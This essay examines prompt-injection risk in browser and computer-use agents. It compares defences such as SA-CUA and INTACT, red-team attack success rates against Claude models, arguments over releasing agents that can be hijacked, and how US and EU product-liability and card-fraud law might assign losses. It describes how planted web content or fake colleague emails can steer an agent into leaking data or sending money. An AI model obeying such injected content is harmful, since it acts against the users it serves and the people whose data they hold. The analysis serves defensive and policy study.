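SA-CUA is a large improvement on CaMeL-CUA, but it still fails about half of the ordinary tasks. It also uses 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching, and the user has to list trusted websites and contacts first. Its design rules out some tasks. For example, if the user asks for a laptop that meets some condition and the only evidence is the seller's description, the agent has nothing independent to check that description against. SA-CUA also doesn't protect confidentiality, so it could still post private information publicly by mistake.

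A vendor could reply that a better model achieves the same safety without the loss. When Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude with its normal safeguards, Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both emails from a fake colleague. Most users would understandably prefer Opus 5 to an agent that fails half the time. But ten attacks are too few to put a limit on the risk, and Opus 5 did much worse in coding tests against an attacker that Gray Swan had trained for longer. SA-CUA's protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is, as long as its software uncovers the right parts of the screen. In a check of 160 screens, the software never uncovered free text that an outsider could have written, but it also hid more than half of the material that was safe to show.

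*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a design that gives up much less usefulness. It runs on an ordinary browser and records who created each element of a page and what that element can do. It shows the model one element at a time, so the text of an advert can't influence what the model does with the checkout button. Software then allows only actions that the element supports, and asks the user before acting on anything that came from a third party.

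On 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8 percent of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1 percent for a conventional planner. The design disrupted only 3.7 percent of tasks. The attacks that got through could only trigger a request for the user's consent. This limits what an attack can do, but it leaves the final decision to a user who may be tired of approving requests.

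INTACT also protects against a narrower set of attacks. Iqbal trusts whatever a website's own server delivers, which seems to include the emails in Gmail and the comments on Reddit. Showing elements separately should still restrict what such text can do, but the user might not get a consent request. The design covers only the agent's planning on a single page, while many of the disclosed attacks began on one site and did their damage on another.

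## Does a clear warning justify releasing an agent that can be hijacked?

Engineers can build agents that are very hard to hijack, but those agents fail at many ordinary tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic instead released more capable agents with safeguards that usually work, and warned users that the safeguards sometimes fail. Critics have objected since the first releases, and the companies have defended themselves in several ways.

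### The case for release

OpenAI's defence is that users should be free to choose. When it introduced the Elevated Risk labels, it argued that AI products can be more helpful when connected to apps and the web, and that some users "may be comfortable taking on these risks". People are free to take other risks, such as riding motorcycles or lending money to unreliable relatives, and an outsider can't easily judge how valuable an agent is to someone who finds typing painful. A company that withheld the product until it was perfectly safe would be deciding for everyone whether the risk is worth taking.

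The argument is strongest when the person who accepts the risk is the one who bears it. OpenAI thinks the choice matters especially when users are working with "their private data". A user's own tax return fits that description, but an inbox also holds other people's private data.

Anthropic gave a different reason for its August 2025 pilot. It argued that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice, so a limited release would reveal attacks that the tests had missed. There is some evidence that it did, since Anthropic reported a year later that it trains Claude on a library of attacks collected from its automated attackers, outside testers and "real-world monitoring". But it didn't say how many came from monitoring, so outsiders can't tell whether exposing real users taught the company much that paid testers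 would have missed.

Anthropic also called browser agents "inevitable" and pointed out that others were already appearing. This argument is weaker, because a company could use it to justify releasing almost anything. Franziska Roesner, who studied seven of these browsers with David Kohlbrenner, said in a University of Washington news release that competitive pressure is pushing companies to release the browsers while "how to make them safe is still an open question".

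OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to online scams provides another argument for release. Nobody expects scams to end or proposes withdrawing email because of them, so a product needn't be free of hostile risks before people may use it. But the comparison doesn't establish that a warning is enough, because email providers also filter out scams and banks refund some of the losses. The Decoder rejected the comparison and argued that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone fixes the underlying flaw.

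### The case against

Simon Willison credited Anthropic with the most "open-eyed" approach to the problem he had seen, and accepted that many people want browser agents. He still called the pilot's 11.2 percent attack success rate "catastrophic", and wrote that he had trouble imagining that releasing such agents would be a good idea without "100% reliable protection". His reason was that, in August 2025, he knew of no convincing way to make a model tell trusted instructions from untrusted content.

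He also doubted that it was reasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about the risk. This objection applies to the warning itself, because a warning leaves the decision to the user. The experiments on warnings and approval requests mostly support him.

Kohlbrenner said in the university's release that "browser agents aren't ready for the public". He applied this even to fairly savvy users whose browsers hold the credentials for their email or bank, so in his view knowing about the danger isn't enough protection. On their project page, he and Roesner more mildly recommend that users "proceed with caution", particularly with Claude for Chrome, because a browser extension can insert code into web pages. The two statements are compatible, since someone can think that companies released a product too early and still advise the people who use it.

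Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, reached a similar conclusion from an attack on Comet. He wrote in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* that AIs "are not ready to be personal assistants".

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner went further, advising that companies' security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner's concerns included prompt injection, but also agents booking the wrong flights and employees having agents complete their security training. Better resistance to attackers wouldn't solve the last two problems. Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans rarely last, and that organisations should assess the AI service behind each browser.

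Gartner was advising customers, so its report doesn't settle whether vendors should have released the browsers. But it does point to a difference between a large company, where a security chief can overrule an employee's decision to accept the risk, and the freelance bookkeeper, who has only the warning.

### Have better defences answered the critics?

The verdicts from Gartner and from Roesner and Kohlbrenner are too old to apply to Claude today without newer evidence. Gartner gave its advice in late 2025, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in January and February 2026. Gartner limited its advice to "for now", and Kohlbrenner said that agents "may get there in time". Vendors have since replaced or improved the products. When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in August 2026, it reported attack success rates between zero and 0.3 percent with its full safeguards,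 depending on the model.

The same announcement gives a reason for caution. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. In a later test against professional red-teamers, 16.7 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards from that November. The tests also differed in their settings and scoring, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But customers who relied on the first number in 2025 may have been at much greater risk from a skilled attacker than they thought, and future tests could likewise find successful attacks where today's tests found none.

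Lower attack success rates also don't resolve every objection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner objected partly to the browsers' architecture, which a more resistant model doesn't change. Willison asked for complete reliability, which no vendor offers. That standard seems too strict, since hardly any product people use online could meet it.

His doubt about users' decisions is harder to dismiss, but falling hijacking rates help answer it indirectly. Most drivers couldn't choose well between brake designs, and they don't need to, because brakes nearly always work. If hijackings became rare and mild enough, users wouldn't need to make good security decisions either. The agent's safety would then justify the release, and the warning would add very little to the case for it. Anthropic made roughly this argument in August 2026, when it wrote that its defences made it confident enough to release the extension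 widely. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity would need comparable browser results to make the same argument convincingly.

### From 1,000 volunteers to every paying customer

A warning may be enough for informed volunteers in a small preview, but not for a feature that millions of people receive by default. Anthropic's extension is a useful test of this possible compromise because the company began with a small pilot and changed several conditions as it expanded.

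| | Pilot, August 2025 | General availability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist | Every paying customer |
| Financial sites | Blocked | Open with the user's permission |
| Approval | Claude asks before high-risk actions, with an experimental autonomous mode | Claude approves actions it judges safe, by default |
| Attacks that succeed with safeguards | 11.2% | 0 to 0.3%, in a different test |
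| Uses Anthropic advises against | Financial, legal and medical | The same, plus sensitive work accounts and other people's personal information |

The pilot's users had applied to join an open experiment, and Anthropic had tried to keep it away from sensitive setups and sites. The product had so few users that criminals had little reason to write attacks for it. A warning is a much more convincing basis for consent under these conditions, although the people the users corresponded with hadn't agreed to the risk.

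A small preview may not teach Anthropic as much about real attacks as it wanted. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents read 10,000 pages a year, as the bookkeeper's did in the earlier calculation. If one page in a million were hostile, the agents would meet about ten injections among the 10 million pages they read that year and, at an 11.2 percent success rate, obey about one. Anthropic would learn a great deal about how people use the agent and how often its classifiers raise false alarms, but very little about criminals. It would need far more users to find many real attacks, and it would then be harder to ensure that each was an informed volunteer.

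Calling a product a preview also does little to guarantee that few people will use it. OpenAI called Operator a preview when it offered it to Pro subscribers across the United States. Claude's extension had more than three million users months before Anthropic declared it generally available.

Today's extension also doesn't fully match the other half of the compromise, because customers still have to install it. But Anthropic no longer chooses who can, and it has relaxed some of the pilot's restrictions while advising against more kinds of use. Better safeguards may justify these changes.

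How many people get an agent matters less than who they are and what their agents can access. A preview for 1,000 lawyers whose agents could read client files would be harder to defend than a release to a million people whose agents could read only public pages. If a company turns an agent on for people who never asked for it, they haven't consented just because they saw a warning and didn't turn it off, so the company has to show that the agent is safe enough to release without their consent.

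### What American product law makes of warnings

Courts have long had to decide whether a warning excuses a dangerous product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* generally requires a manufacturer to adopt a reasonable safer design instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Warnings may fail because users never see them, aren't paying attention or have little reason to follow them. An older version of the Restatement let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, and did not consider a product defective if it was safe when they did. The article *Remove Child Before Washing* describes the two positions as obviously in conflict.

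The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how the newer rule can work in practice. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned users never to combine those sizes and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez ignored all the label's instructions, though he believed the rim was 16 inches.

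His expert testified that a stronger wire bead, the part of the tyre that grips the rim, would have prevented the injury. Competitors had adopted such beads by the early 1980s, and Goodrich began using one in 1991, a year after it made this tyre. Goodrich argued that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the label. The dissenting justices agreed that the warning was clear and could have been followed, and noted few reports of such accidents with labelled tyres. The majority upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective, treating the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh alongside the safer design.

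Someone making the same argument about a browser agent would have to identify a safer design that kept the agent useful. Texas law doesn't require a manufacturer to "destroy the utility of his product", so a court would probably not expect a vendor to adopt a design like SA-CUA, which fails half of ordinary tasks. Blocking financial sites is more promising. Anthropic blocked them in its pilot and still strongly advises against using Claude to manage money, so restoring the block would remove little that the company recommends. Anthropic could answer that asking for permission is a reasonable alternative, because some people only want to check a balance.

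A safer design is harder to find for email, since an agent can't summarise an inbox without reading what strangers have sent. Under an exception in the Restatement, adequate warnings are normally enough if no reasonable design would avoid the risk. OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved could therefore help its defence, but only for the part of the risk that narrower permissions or better checks couldn't have removed.

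The comparison with Martinez is limited because the strict liability rule in his case covers physical harm to people and property, while a hijacked agent mostly leaks data or loses money. The case is therefore better evidence of how courts think about warnings than of what the bookkeeper could recover.

### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, even if the customer uses it through the cloud, and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

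A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what one customer knew. They consider how the product is presented, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. Approving an agent's request without reading it carefully might also count as foreseeable misuse.

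Several of the directive's rules suit prompt injection well:

- A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and a manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a criminal exploited the defect.
- A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from software, or a lack of safety updates, within its control.
- If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. She can also ask the court to make the vendor disclose relevant evidence.
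- A contract can't exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A court can reduce compensation if she was at fault, for example because she negligently failed to install a security update.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A vendor that has warned users about prompt injection for years would struggle to use this defense for the general weakness, though it might succeed for an entirely new attack technique.

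An agent that can be hijacked isn't necessarily defective under the directive. A vendor could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfect resistance to an attack when nobody has found a complete defense, and the directive doesn't treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists. A user could reply that the vendor advertised the agent for use with signed-in email accounts. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

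Even if an agent is defective, the directive covers few of the likely losses.

| Loss from a hijacking | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The user's family photos, deleted with no backup | Yes, as destroyed data |
| The same photos, restored at no cost | Usually not, because she has no material loss |
| Client records that the bookkeeper uses for work, deleted | No, because the directive excludes data used professionally |
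| Client files, copied by an attacker | No, because a leak is not destruction or corruption |
| Money sent to an attacker | Probably not, as a purely economic loss |

The bookkeeper might still have claims under data-protection or contract law, which the directive leaves in place. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to products already on the market. A software update brings an existing product under the new rules only if it substantially modifies the product, so it is unclear whether or when they would cover the current Claude extension.

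### Who should bear the loss?

Anthropic tells customers on its safety page that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" that Claude performs on their behalf, including messages, purchases and access to data. This is sensible for ordinary use. If the bookkeeper tells Claude to order paper, the shop should be able to rely on the order, and if she has it write an insulting email, she shouldn't be able to blame the software. But Anthropic doesn't explain whether an action caused by an attacker also counts as performed on her behalf.

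A vendor can't infer from a warning alone that a user consented to the risk of hijacking, or from her consent alone that she should bear any loss. She may see the warning without consenting, and if she does consent, she may still expect the vendor to take care. Whether she was warned also doesn't by itself determine who is liable. Goodrich had warned Martinez and still had to pay, while someone who drops her phone in a river bears the loss even though nobody warned her.

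A fair rule would also consider who could have prevented the loss and who can best afford it. The vendor controls the model, the classifiers and the updates, and can spread losses across its customers, while the user decides which accounts to connect. If the bookkeeper ignored a clear warning about client files, that seems a good reason for her to bear part of the loss, though a weaker one if Anthropic had advertised the agent for handling invoices.

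Other companies may also be involved, such as the browser's maker or the website that hosted the planted text. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the EU's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that making providers disclose information doesn't solve the problem of responsibility divided among many parties. Warning the user doesn't solve it either.

### How the law treats card fraud

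Card law decides who pays for fraud regardless of whether the customer consented to the risk. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a card issuer can charge a customer up to $50 for unauthorised use, but only if it has told her about that limit and how to report a loss. If a thief orders goods online with only her card number, she owes nothing. This notice works in the opposite way to a vendor's warning, because the issuer must give it before charging the customer anything and can't use it to charge her more than $50.

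Debit cards have a different rule. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even a customer who writes her PIN on the card doesn't lose her protection, and no agreement with the bank can increase her liability. Her liability depends on how quickly she reports the loss. Her limit is $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft, and $500 if she takes longer. If she hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the fraud, she can be liable for everything the thief takes after that.

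European payment law is stricter about carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) generally limits a customer's loss from a lost, stolen or misappropriated card to €50, but the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that this limit does not apply if the customer was grossly negligent. A warning could matter indirectly under this rule if ignoring it helped to show gross negligence.

These rules may not protect someone whose agent is hijacked. In the United States, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or colleague is liable if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases. A bank could argue that the agent is like the relative. The cardholder could answer that the attacker was the buyer, since unauthorised use includes transactions that someone initiates through fraud. The rules were written for people using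 cards and don't settle which argument is right.

A vendor could offer similar protection by refunding losses above a small fixed amount from any confirmed hijacking that the customer reports promptly. This would give the vendor a reason to prevent attacks while leaving users a reason to be careful. The scheme would have problems, because a vendor can't reverse a payment as easily as a bank, some customers would make false claims, and a refund can't undo the leak of a file. One new attack could also produce thousands of claims in the same week. Still, if hijackings that cost customers money are as rare as Anthropic's tests suggest, covering those losses should be fairly cheap. If they turn out to be common, the vendor is better able to pay for them than the bookkeeper.
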